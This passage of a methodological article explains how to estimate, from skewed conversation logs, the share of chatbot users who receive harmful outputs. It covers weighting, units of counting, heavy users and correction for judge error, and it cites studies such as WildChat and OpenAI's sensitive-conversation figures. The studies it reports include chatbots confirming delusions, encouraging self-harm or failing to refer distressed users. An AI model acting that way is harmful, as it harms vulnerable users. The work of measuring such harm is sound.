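# Estimating how often a chatbot's users receive harmful outputs from an unrepresentative sample of logs: post-stratification by inferred demographics and its limits

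## Defining the rate, the population and the unit of counting

Chatbot providers, regulators and researchers often want to know what share of a service's users receive a harmful output in a given week, such as a reply that confirms a delusion, recommends a dangerous dose of a drug or encourages self-harm. The evidence is usually a set of conversation logs, which usually overrepresents some users. Estimating the rate for the whole user base from these logs is a problem of survey statistics, much like forecasting an election from a poll that reached too many pensioners. The standard remedy is *post-stratification*, in which the analyst computes the rate within each group of users, then averages these rates, weighting each by the group's share of the user base. Chatbot logs rarely record who the user is, so the analyst first has to guess age, gender or some other attribute from names, text or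 metadata, and some of the guesses will be wrong.

A company can draw a representative sample of its own traffic. Researchers at OpenAI and two universities classified such a sample of ChatGPT conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders mostly work with conversations that users have donated or agreed to publish. WildChat, a large public collection, holds chats between free GPT-powered chatbots and visitors to Hugging Face, who let researchers publish the text in return for access. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active ones.

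Insiders can end up with a skewed sample too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To study the preceding year, they had to use conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because the company keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time.

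### Harmful outputs, distress and realised harm

The *target population* is all the users, conversations or messages the analyst wants to describe. The *harm rate* is the share of those units with at least one harmful output, as defined by a written rubric. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose fixing such definitions in advance with a fill-in-the-blanks question: how many risk events occur among which subjects, with what opportunity for harm, over what period? In their example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the event is a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year.

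The blanks separate the user's state from the chatbot's conduct. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 12 million conversations in which a US user sought this kind of support, and about 4 million in which the chatbot also responded badly. Using the 12 million as a count of harmful outputs would overstate it by a factor of three, and probably more. The 4 million rests on failure rates that OpenAI published for deliberately difficult test conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates on those tests do not represent average traffic.

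Harmfulness is a property of the reply. An annotator, who may be a person or another language model, compares the reply and its surrounding conversation with the rubric and decides whether the reply is harmful. Sharma and colleagues used a four-level scale of what they call reality distortion potential. At the lowest level, the chatbot gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings. In a mild case it fails to challenge a mistaken statistic, in a moderate case it validates a questionable belief, and in a severe case it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. They found the severe level in 0.076% of conversations. Their scales for two related problems, handing moral judgments over to the chatbot and handing decisions over to it, largely describe what the user does ("User outsources many decisions and actions across domains"). An analyst who wanted a rate of harmful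 outputs would have to rewrite those scales to describe the reply.

Related quantities differ widely in the same dataset. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis, which is more than four times the rate of severe reality distortion potential. Visible resulting harm was rarer than either. In 0.048% of conversations the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice often do not come back to tell the chatbot. Logs therefore capture realised harm poorly, and the harm rate as used from here on does not measure it.

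Users who show more signs of distress do not necessarily receive bad replies more often. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, matched the donated chat histories of 766 people to their scores on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire. Participants at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms sought support in 11.3% of the conversations examined, compared with 5.3% for the others. Yet in health and mental-health conversations, ChatGPT pointed the two groups towards professional help at almost the same rate (16.9% and 16.0%). A monitoring system would therefore find a large difference between these groups if it counted signs of distress, but almost none if it counted missing referrals.

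The widely quoted figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) are rates of distress among users. OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported a 65% fall in chatbot replies that do not fully comply with its guidelines in these conversations. Nobody can calculate a harm rate from these two numbers without knowing how common such replies were before the fall.

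A rubric must also specify how much context the annotator may see. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, had a language model score real health conversations twice, once in isolation and once alongside what the user had disclosed in earlier chats. Including those disclosures raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for example, is harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. A rate computed with user histories therefore measures something different from one computed without them, even if both are labelled "unsafe health advice".

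### Users, conversations and messages

Beside its 0.07% of weekly users, OpenAI gave a second figure for possible psychosis or mania: 0.01% of messages. Both describe the same conversations. Gizmodo converted them into counts, about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week, on the basis of 18 billion weekly messages in all. That comes to roughly three flagged messages per affected user. The average user accounts for far more messages than that: 22 or 23 on these figures, or about 25 on the slightly earlier ones in United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The two rates are therefore tied together by simple arithmetic:

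$$\text{message rate} = \text{user rate} \times \frac{\text{flagged messages per affected user}}{\text{messages per user}} = 0.07\% \times \frac{3.2}{22.5} \approx 0.01\%$$

The message rate is seven times lower than the user rate because most of an affected user's messages in a week are not flagged, and none of anyone else's are. The estimate of three flagged messages per affected user is imprecise because OpenAI rounded the message rate to one digit. The true value could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 4.8.

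The same calculation for heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot (0.15% of users, 0.03% of messages) gives between four and five. It doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI's 0.15% of users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while its 0.05% of messages covers explicit and implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts. Their ratio therefore reflects a difference in definition as well as in unit. The categories also can't be added together, since one user may appear in several.

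A smaller unit of counting can give a higher rate. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that 34% of WildChat's English-language conversations involve a request for fiction, but only 7.1% did when they kept one conversation per user. Among users who generated fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction is not a harm, but the share would fall in the same way for anything that a few people do constantly.

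"The rate" can mean any of three quantities. Suppose user $i$ has $n_i$ conversations, of which $h_i$ contain a harmful output.

| Quantity | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation rate | $\sum h_i / \sum n_i$ | The share of all conversations with a harmful output |
| Average per-user rate | mean of $h_i / n_i$ | The share for a typical user, each user counting once |
| User rate | share of users with $h_i \geq 1$ | The share of users who meet at least one harmful output |

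Gupta and colleagues' 34% is a rate of the first kind, and their 7.1% approximates the second. Unlike the other two, the user rate grows with the amount of use even if every conversation carries the same risk. If each conversation independently had a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful output, a user's weekly risk would be 0.1% with one conversation a week and about 2% with twenty. In the health chats that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, about one conversation in five was high-risk, but more than half of the users had at least one such conversation.

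The best unit to count depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know how often the model fails can reasonably count conversations or messages. A regulator who wants to know how many people a product affects needs to count users, and cannot calculate that number from a conversation rate alone. Sharma and colleagues point out that 0.076% of a hundred million daily conversations would be 76,000. They cannot tell whether those conversations would involve 76,000 people or a few thousand who each had many, because they did not link conversations by the same user.

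The choice of unit also affects who enters the sample. An analyst who samples messages at random selects users in proportion to how many messages they send. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes people who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. Someone with 20,000 messages over half a year averages about 770 a week, and is about thirty times as likely as the average ChatGPT user to supply any given message in the sample. This matters more because heavy users may receive different outputs from everyone else. In those logs, a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the conversation would continue for more than twice as long, so some of the content of concern is in the longest conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025) likewise found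 that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that Bing Copilot users who were active on more days also held more conversations per day, wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks. They averaged within each user before averaging across users so that the busiest users would not dominate the results. Sehgal and colleagues gave each participant equal weight in their main comparisons. Either method gives something close to the average per-user rate, but neither accounts for people who never appear in the logs.

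### From a week to a year

A user rate needs a stated period, and a weekly rate can't be converted to a yearly one without knowing how often the same users are affected again. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly figure for a fixed user base could be anywhere from 0.07%, if the same people are affected every week, to 3.6%, if a completely new set of people is affected every week.

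The limited evidence suggests a value below the top of that range. Hicke and Tomlinson report that individual people changed how they used Copilot very little over six months. Sehgal and colleagues found that, among participants with at least six active months, those with more depressive symptoms had more months in which mental-health conversations exceeded 5% of their use. Neither study measures how often the same person receives a second harmful output, so neither provides a conversion factor. The denominator also changes, because more people use a service over a year than in any one week.

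Multiplying the weekly rate by 52 gives a valid count of affected *user-weeks*, about 36 per thousand users per year. Mengesha and colleagues similarly scaled OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% up to monthly and then yearly totals of conversations about suicide. They acknowledge that this method undercounts when a user has several such conversations in a week and overcounts when a conversation lasts more than a week.

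### The example service

The calculations from here on all use the same invented chatbot, which has 10 million weekly users, 60% of them under 35 and 40% aged 35 or over. The unit of counting is a user active in a given week. In that week, 0.2% of the younger users and 0.8% of the older users receive at least one harmful output.

| | Under 35 | 35 or over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 6,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
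| Users with a harmful output | 12,000 | 32,000 | 44,000 |
| True harm rate | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.44% |
| Users in the log sample | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Of these, with a harmful output | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Rate in the log sample | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.26% |

The analyst sees only the log sample, in which the overall rate is 0.26%. Applying that rate to the whole service gives an estimate of 26,000 affected users, which is 18,000 too few. The sample gives the right rate for each age group, but its overall rate is too low because nine-tenths of the logged users belong to the group with the lower rate. With 100,000 logged users, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23% to 0.29%, well below the true rate. Logging a million users in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around the same wrong rate.

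### When selection distorts the rate

Three letters are enough to say when this happens. For each user, let $Y = 1$ if the user received a harmful output in the week and 0 otherwise, let $R = 1$ if the user is in the log sample, and let $X$ stand for the attributes available for weighting, here the age group. The analyst wants $P(Y=1)$, the probability of harm across all users, and observes $P(Y=1 \mid R=1)$, the probability among logged users. Bayes' rule connects them:

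$$P(Y=1 \mid R=1) = P(Y=1) \times \frac{P(R=1 \mid Y=1)}{P(R=1)}$$

The fraction is the chance that a harmed user enters the sample divided by the chance for users in general. In the example, the sample includes 1% of all users but only 0.59% of harmed users (260 of 44,000), so the fraction is 0.59. Multiplying the true rate of 0.44% by 0.59 gives the observed rate of 0.26%.

**When selection is unrelated to harm**, the fraction equals one and the raw rate is correct apart from chance. Random sampling guarantees this only for the unit drawn. A random sample of conversations gives an unbiased estimate of the rate per conversation, but heavy users are over-represented among the users it contains.

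At the example service, selection is related to harm only through $X$. Younger users have a 1.5% chance of entering the logs and older ones 0.25%, but within an age group harmed and unharmed users have the same chance. Statisticians call such selection *ignorable* given $X$, or say that the data are "missing at random". The harm rates within the groups can therefore be trusted, and post-stratification only has to restore the groups' true proportions.

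**Selection related to harm even within levels of $X$.** In this case the sample's rates within groups are also wrong, and reweighting by $X$ cannot correct them. One cause is an attribute missing from $X$. If heavy users of every age are more likely both to be logged and to receive a harmful output, weighting by age alone will not remove the bias, though adding a measure of use to $X$ might. The other cause is *outcome-driven selection*, in which the chatbot's output, or the user's reaction to it, changes the chance of being logged. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues used show how this could happen. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, their umbrella term for the distortions described above, received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation across subject areas. A dataset built from approved conversations would therefore contain too many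 of them, and weighting by subject would not correct this. Conversations in which users had visibly acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it had well below average approval, so the same dataset would contain too few of them.

The *selection ratio*, $k$, is the chance that a harmed user enters the sample divided by the chance that an unharmed user with the same $X$ does. Ignorable selection means $k = 1$ in every group. If $k$ were 2 among the example's older users, their rate in the logs would be about 1.6% instead of 0.8%. The logged rate would also be 1.6% if that were the true rate and selection were ignorable, and an analyst could not distinguish the two cases using only $Y$ and $X$ for the logged users.

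## Examining who and what is missing from the logs

Researchers cannot determine the selection ratio from logs alone, but they can usually tell from how the logs were collected which users could never have appeared in them and which conversations dropped out later. Most published research on chatbot use relies on four kinds of log: random samples providers draw from their own traffic, conversations researchers collect in exchange for free access, conversations users share through public links, and histories users donate.

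### Random samples from a provider

OpenAI publishes regular statistics on ChatGPT use, called Signals. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes a random sample of 100,000 conversations a month, or 1.8 million from July 2024 to December 2025. Before analysis, OpenAI removes deleted conversations and all conversations from users who opted out of model training, users who say they are under 18, and deactivated or banned accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, so enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex are also missing. Business use would be scarce in any log built from training data, because OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default.

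Even this sample therefore represents a narrower population than everyone who uses ChatGPT, and several of the exclusions could be related to harm. Companies ban accounts partly because of what the owners ask for. People may delete a conversation because it upset them. The methodology page doesn't give the number of users that each exclusion removes, so outsiders can't work out how much it matters. If $m$ is the share of users excluded, the error is

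$$\text{rate among the rest} - \text{true rate} = m \times (\text{rate among the rest} - \text{rate among the excluded})$$

Suppose the example service's logs excluded 5% of its weekly users, and 2% of those 500,000 people received a harmful output. The logs would then miss 10,000 of the 44,000 affected users, and a perfect random sample of everyone else would give a rate of 0.36% instead of 0.44%.

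Some of the text is missing as well. OpenAI's classifiers receive at most ten earlier messages from a conversation, each cut to 5,000 characters. They could easily miss a delusion that a chatbot had reinforced over several hundred messages.

### Free access in exchange for consent

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two chatbots, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share machine-learning models. Anyone who accepted two consent notices could use the chatbots without an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, 22% of them in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. They held back 14,743 conversations for a benchmark and removed personal details, including names that an analyst might have used to guess gender. They also suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from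 July to October 2023 because of its cost.

Nobody asked these users their age, gender or occupation. Gupta and colleagues suggest they are probably more technical than average, and that some may have come because they could not afford ChatGPT, lived where it is banned, or wanted to get the model to produce prohibited content. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Trust No Bot* that the set-up may attract people with sensitive or disallowed tasks.

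OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5.2% of the chatbot's replies in WildChat, but only 0.3% in ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to save through a browser extension. The flagged WildChat replies were mostly sexual if they resemble the flagged user messages. Being flagged is not the same as being harmful under a rubric, but both collections came from the same company's models, and a gap this large is hard to explain without differences in who used them and what they chose to keep. Zhao and colleagues also found that toxic replies fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023, so a rate pooled over all of WildChat doesn't apply to any single version of the chatbot.

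Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison with Bing Copilot is the best evidence of how far WildChat's users differ from those of a mainstream product. To capture people's use from the beginning, Hicke and Tomlinson excluded anyone who used Copilot between January and March 2024. From those who appeared between April and September, they sampled about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 with 50 or more, for a total of 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. Most people use Copilot on only a few days, so this sample deliberately over-represents heavy users, and the two products' users have to be compared within activity groups.

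Copilot identified users by their logins and cookies. WildChat records only a scrambled version of the IP address, so someone who chats from home and from a café counts as two users, and everyone in an office on one connection may count as one. To remove shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson discarded addresses with more than 161 conversations, or with more than three countries, states or languages. This removed 0.2% of addresses but about a fifth of all conversations. They also excluded conversations after August 2024, when automated prompts with identical wording began to dominate the data.

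The remaining users had very different interests. The table shows the percentage of conversations on each of five subjects, by the number of days users were active.

| Subject | Copilot, 1–10 days | Copilot, 26+ days | WildChat, 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Entertainment | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Shopping | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

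WildChat's light users are more extreme than Copilot's heavy users on all five subjects, so giving WildChat's light users more weight would not make the collection representative of ordinary users. Some of the gap must come from the product, because Bing Copilot is part of a search engine and 62% of its conversations at the start of the period were simple requests for facts. That share fell to 49% by the end, mainly because new users had different habits, so a log can become outdated even if the people in it don't change their habits.

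### Publicly shared links

For *ShareChat* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for the links that chatbots create when someone shares a conversation. They collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. A conversation could be collected only if its user chose to share it and the archive found the link. Conversations that people keep private, probably including most of those about health or family trouble, have almost no chance of appearing in the dataset.

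The collection has user identifiers only for Perplexity, so nobody can use it as a whole to calculate what share of users received harmful outputs or check whether a few people supplied most of the links. ChatGPT accounts for 72% of the conversations, while fewer than a thousand come from Claude. Yan and colleagues say they can't separate real differences in how often people share conversations from artefacts of the search.

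OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 3.2% of replies in ShareChat, compared with 5.2% in WildChat. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower toxicity to self-selection, which is plausible, but ShareChat also includes later models and models from other companies. Its overall rate combines rates ranging from 1.8% for Perplexity to 6.3% for Grok, so it would be higher if the archive held more Grok links. Sharing could also raise a harm rate, since people may post a link because a reply is bizarre or alarming.

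### Donated histories

A donated history can span years and include everything still in a person's account. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Participants requested their data from OpenAI under the EU's data-protection law and received $5 for donating their conversations, plus smaller sums for a survey and other files. To qualify, each needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. About 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million apparent users had a single conversation, and 837 would have qualified.

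Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 WildChat users who met the same usage threshold, and the donors' conversations were still more than twice as long (6.0 exchanges versus 2.6). Matching people on how much they use a chatbot evidently leaves differences in how they use it. The donors were 61% male, and 44% were aged 25 to 34. The gender split seems unlikely to represent ChatGPT's users, since Chatterji and colleagues found that the early male majority had shrunk dramatically by mid-2025.

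Surveying people who refuse to donate their logs is a poor substitute for having the logs. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), Cheng, Lam and colleagues analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 donors and found that the donors underestimated how often they had asked a chatbot to make personal judgments for them. Logs from people who donate because a chatbot has hurt them may show in detail how harm develops, but they can't be used to estimate how often users are harmed, because every one of these donors has been.

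Members of paid panels differ from the general public even before anyone asks them to donate their logs. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 5% of US online crowdworkers have never used a chat model, whereas 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT in June 2025. This gap suggests that panel members are unusually comfortable with technology, and that a panel will contain too few hesitant or recent users. The gap is not itself an error, because people who don't use chatbots are outside the target population here.

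Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of who drops out, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. To find out how often Prolific workers use ChatGPT to answer surveys, they asked 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories for an earlier study to share their Prolific records as well.

| Stage | People remaining | Known about those lost at this stage |
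|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers who use ChatGPT and answered the screening questions | 4,600 | Almost nothing |
| Used ChatGPT at least weekly, for at least a month | 2,884 | Screening answers |
| Donated their ChatGPT history | 767 | Screening answers |
| Also donated their Prolific records | 425 | ChatGPT history and demographics |
| Had at least one usable submission | 408 | ChatGPT history and demographics |

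The 425 donors barely differed from the 342 people who did not send their Prolific records. The median donor had 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day and the median non-donor 0.259. Both groups sent a median of 1.18 messages a day, and differences in age, gender, ethnicity and country were small.

This is reassuring only about the last request, for a list of paid surveys, which 342 people declined after handing over their ChatGPT histories. People with chats too private to share would mostly have left one stage earlier, when 2,117 of the 2,884 eligible people dropped out, and no researcher has their histories to compare. The people who remained may be alike because the reluctant ones had already left. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues limit their conclusion to "this already selected cohort". They also compared how much people used ChatGPT, but two groups with equal use could receive harmful outputs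 at different rates. Medians are also insensitive to the few very heavy users who can account for most of a total.

### What heavy users do to a rate and its standard error

Most of WildChat's fiction requests come from 2% of the people who make them, which shows how much a few heavy users can skew a log. Gupta and colleagues estimated the number of people by counting IP addresses as one person if they were in the same state and had sent very similar prompts. This reduced about 12,900 addresses to about 10,100 people, so the 2% would be around 200 people, with more than 750 fiction conversations each.

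When harmful outputs are concentrated among a few users, an estimate is also far less precise than one would expect from the number of conversations. Suppose the 100,000 logged users of the example service had five conversations each, and each of the 260 affected users received a harmful output in just one. The conversation rate would be 260 in 500,000, or 0.052%. If one of the 260 instead had 500 conversations, all with harmful outputs, the conversation rate would nearly triple to 0.152%, while the user rate would stay at 0.26%.

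The textbook formula treats the conversations as independent and gives the new rate a standard error of 0.006 percentage points. That is much too small, because another sample of 100,000 users would probably miss this person and give a rate near 0.05%. A better formula treats the user as the unit that enters or fails to enter the sample. With $n_i$ conversations for user $i$, $h_i$ of them harmful, and an estimated conversation rate $\hat p$,

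$$\text{SE}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \hat p\, n_i)^2}}{\sum_i n_i}$$

One user with 500 harmful conversations adds about 250,000 to the sum under the square root, while 500 users with one each add only about 500 in total. In the example, the standard error becomes 0.10 percentage points, eighteen times the textbook value, and the usual 95% interval extends below zero. Because the estimate depends so heavily on one user, the sample contains very little information about the conversation rate.

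The survey study has the same problem in real data. Workers used ChatGPT on 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.00%. Treating the submissions as independent would give a 95% interval from 0.97% to 1.02%. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues instead used a *bootstrap* by worker. They repeatedly drew 408 workers at random from the original 408, allowing repeats, and recalculated the rate from all of the drawn workers' submissions. Their interval runs from 0.72% to 1.32%, thirteen times as wide. A simple random sample of about 4,200 submissions would have been as precise. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the rate falls to 0.40%.

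The problem could be even worse in WildChat, where Karnam and colleagues report an average of 1.8 conversations per user with a standard deviation of 247.9. In the extreme case where each user's conversations are all alike, the effective number of users behind a rate computed over conversations is the total number of users divided by one plus the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. For WildChat's 2.6 million users, that comes to about 140. Real users' conversations vary more than this, and some of the largest "users" are probably shared networks or automated programs, but WildChat's millions of conversations are still a poor guide to the precision of such a rate.

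### Auditing a sample

An analyst can check a log for these problems before labelling a single reply.

1. **List every step from user to log.** For WildChat, someone has to find the site, accept the terms and hold a conversation, which then has to survive the researchers' filters and appear in the released file. Record the number of people and conversations before and after each step, and mark the step as known, partly known or unknown. Flag any step at which the chatbot's reply could have affected inclusion, as with public links or logs that users submit as feedback.

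2. **Identify the exact release.** Karnam and colleagues counted 4.7 million conversations in WildChat-4.8M, while Hicke and Tomlinson's figures imply 3.2 million before their own filtering. The difference has to remain an unknown step until the analyst learns what the smaller version leaves out. If someone had removed toxic conversations from it, a harm rate calculated from the rest would be nearly worthless.

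3. **Count users as well as conversations.** State how the log identifies a user, and what share of conversations comes from the most active 1% and 5%. Then calculate the rate three ways: over all conversations, with one randomly chosen conversation per user, and without the heaviest users. Large differences mean that the answer depends on a few people, or on errors in telling people apart.

4. **Compare every available margin.** A *margin* is the distribution of a single attribute, such as age, country, language, subscription plan or subject. Both sides must use the same unit and period. Signals reports age groups as shares of messages, for instance, whereas OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* calculates shares of adult users active in a seven-day period. Published margins contain errors too: OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* cautions that some series, such as topics within a US state,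 rest on relatively few messages and vary more.

5. **Keep a list of the margins that nobody can compare.** WildChat has no ages to set against OpenAI's, and ShareChat has almost no users to count. An attribute on this list may matter more than the ones that happen to be available.

A mismatch between a margin in the sample and the same margin in the population shows that the sample is skewed. Even when the margins match, harmed users may still have been more or less likely than unharmed users to enter the sample. If the log contains no one from a group, such as people under 18 or business customers, weighting cannot restore that group, and the analyst has to exclude it from the target population or find other data. The example service's log includes both age groups, so weighting can restore their proportions.

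## Labelling harmful outputs when they are rare

After auditing a log, an analyst still has to find the harmful replies in it. People can't read all the text in a sample like the example service's, which covers 100,000 users, so a language model called a *judge* usually does most of the labelling. A *classifier* is a smaller, cheaper model that scores each text and flags those above a chosen threshold.

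*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI labels ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each of about 1.3 million conversations, using a separate prompt for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Pinterest also uses an LLM to label posts, and launches a new measure only once the LLM's results are close enough to the majority votes of three human reviewers (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

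The choice of judge can change the measured rate nearly threefold. The *sharetrawl* dataset extends ShareChat to 244,484 publicly shared conversations. Of its nearly two million turns, Detoxify, a classifier for toxic language, flagged 1.69%, while Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.80%. Some of this gap reflects different definitions and thresholds, and some may be error. Separating the two requires comparing each classifier's labels with careful human labels made under the rubric.

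### From the flagged share to the harm rate

That comparison yields two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful units that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless units that it correctly leaves alone. If the true harm rate is $\theta$, the judge flags

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

The first term counts the correct flags, and the second counts the false ones. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 assessed all 10 million users of the example service.

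| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a harmful output | 44,000 | 39,600 | 4,400 |
| Did not | 9,956,000 | 99,560 | 9,856,440 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 139,160 | 9,860,840 |

The judge flags 1.39% of users, more than three times the true rate of 0.44%, and only 28% of its flags are correct. It wrongly flags just 1% of unharmed users, but there are 226 unharmed users for every harmed one.

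Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen* correction, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on medical screening:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.013916 + 0.99 - 1}{0.90 + 0.99 - 1} = 0.0044$$

The correction recovers the true rate of 0.44%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that it fails when the denominator is zero. This happens when a judge flags harmful and harmless units equally often, so its flags contain no information about the rate.

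The corrected rate depends far more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity. If the analyst assumed a sensitivity of 0.90 and it were really 0.80, the corrected rate would be 0.39%, which is still usable. If the analyst assumed a specificity of 0.99 and it were really 0.995, the judge would flag 0.89% of users and the corrected rate would be −0.12%. If the specificity were really 0.985, the corrected rate would be 1.0%, more than double the true rate. The problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong.

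A negative estimate is a useful warning that the assumed specificity is too low or that the flagged share came out low by chance. False positives can't outnumber flags, so if the judge flags 0.89% of a group of users, its specificity for that group must be at least about 99.1%. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that compared pairs of reviewers' comments with a specificity of 0.968, so any flagged share below 3.2% became a corrected rate of zero. A reader could easily mistake that zero for a finding that there were no true cases.

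Sensitivity and specificity also have to be measured for the same unit as the rate. A judge that reads replies one at a time might wrongly flag one harmless reply in a thousand. An average ChatGPT user sends about 22 messages a week, so if the judge's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 2.2% of users who received 22 harmless replies. To reach a specificity of 0.99 per user, it would need about 0.9995 per reply.

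### The cost of knowing the specificity

Analysts estimate both error rates from a *validation set*, a smaller collection of units that people have labelled as well. If it contains $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless units, and the judge has flagged a share $p$ of $n$ units in the log, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0}\right]$$

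where Se and Sp stand for sensitivity and specificity. When harm is rare, $\theta^2$ is tiny and the last term dominates. Edwards and colleagues applied the correction to a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. Their specificity estimate came from just 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected prevalence was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%.

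For the example service, suppose the analyst wants a 95% interval of 0.1 percentage points either side of the estimate. People would have to label about 48,000 unharmed users, even if the log were unlimited and the judge's sensitivity were known. If they instead labelled that many randomly chosen users and counted the harmed ones, they would get an interval of 0.06 points either side without using the judge. The correction is therefore worth using mainly when one validation set can be reused across many weeks or logs, which requires the judge's error rates to stay the same.

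*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) refines this interval and gives a rule for dividing labels between harmful and harmless units. By the variance formula above, the estimate at the example's rates is most precise with about 75 harmless units for every harmful one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with more precise ways to use a random sample of human labels.

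Epidemiologists disputed an estimate of this kind in 2020. Researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for COVID-19 antibodies and found 50 positives. A false-positive rate of 1.5% would have explained all 50. The researchers' revised interval for the prevalence was 0.7% to 1.8%, but *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) finds that the data support such results only if the test's true false-positive rate was close to its measured value of about 0.5%.

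The Santa Clara sample was also unrepresentative. The researchers reweighted the 50 positives to the equivalent of 94 to match the county's population, then corrected for test error. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) warns that this order can understate the uncertainty, and gives an interval of 0.09% to 3.51% instead. Reweighting multiplies false positives along with true ones, so a single false positive in an under-represented group can count several times.

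### OpenAI's estimates and its hard test sets

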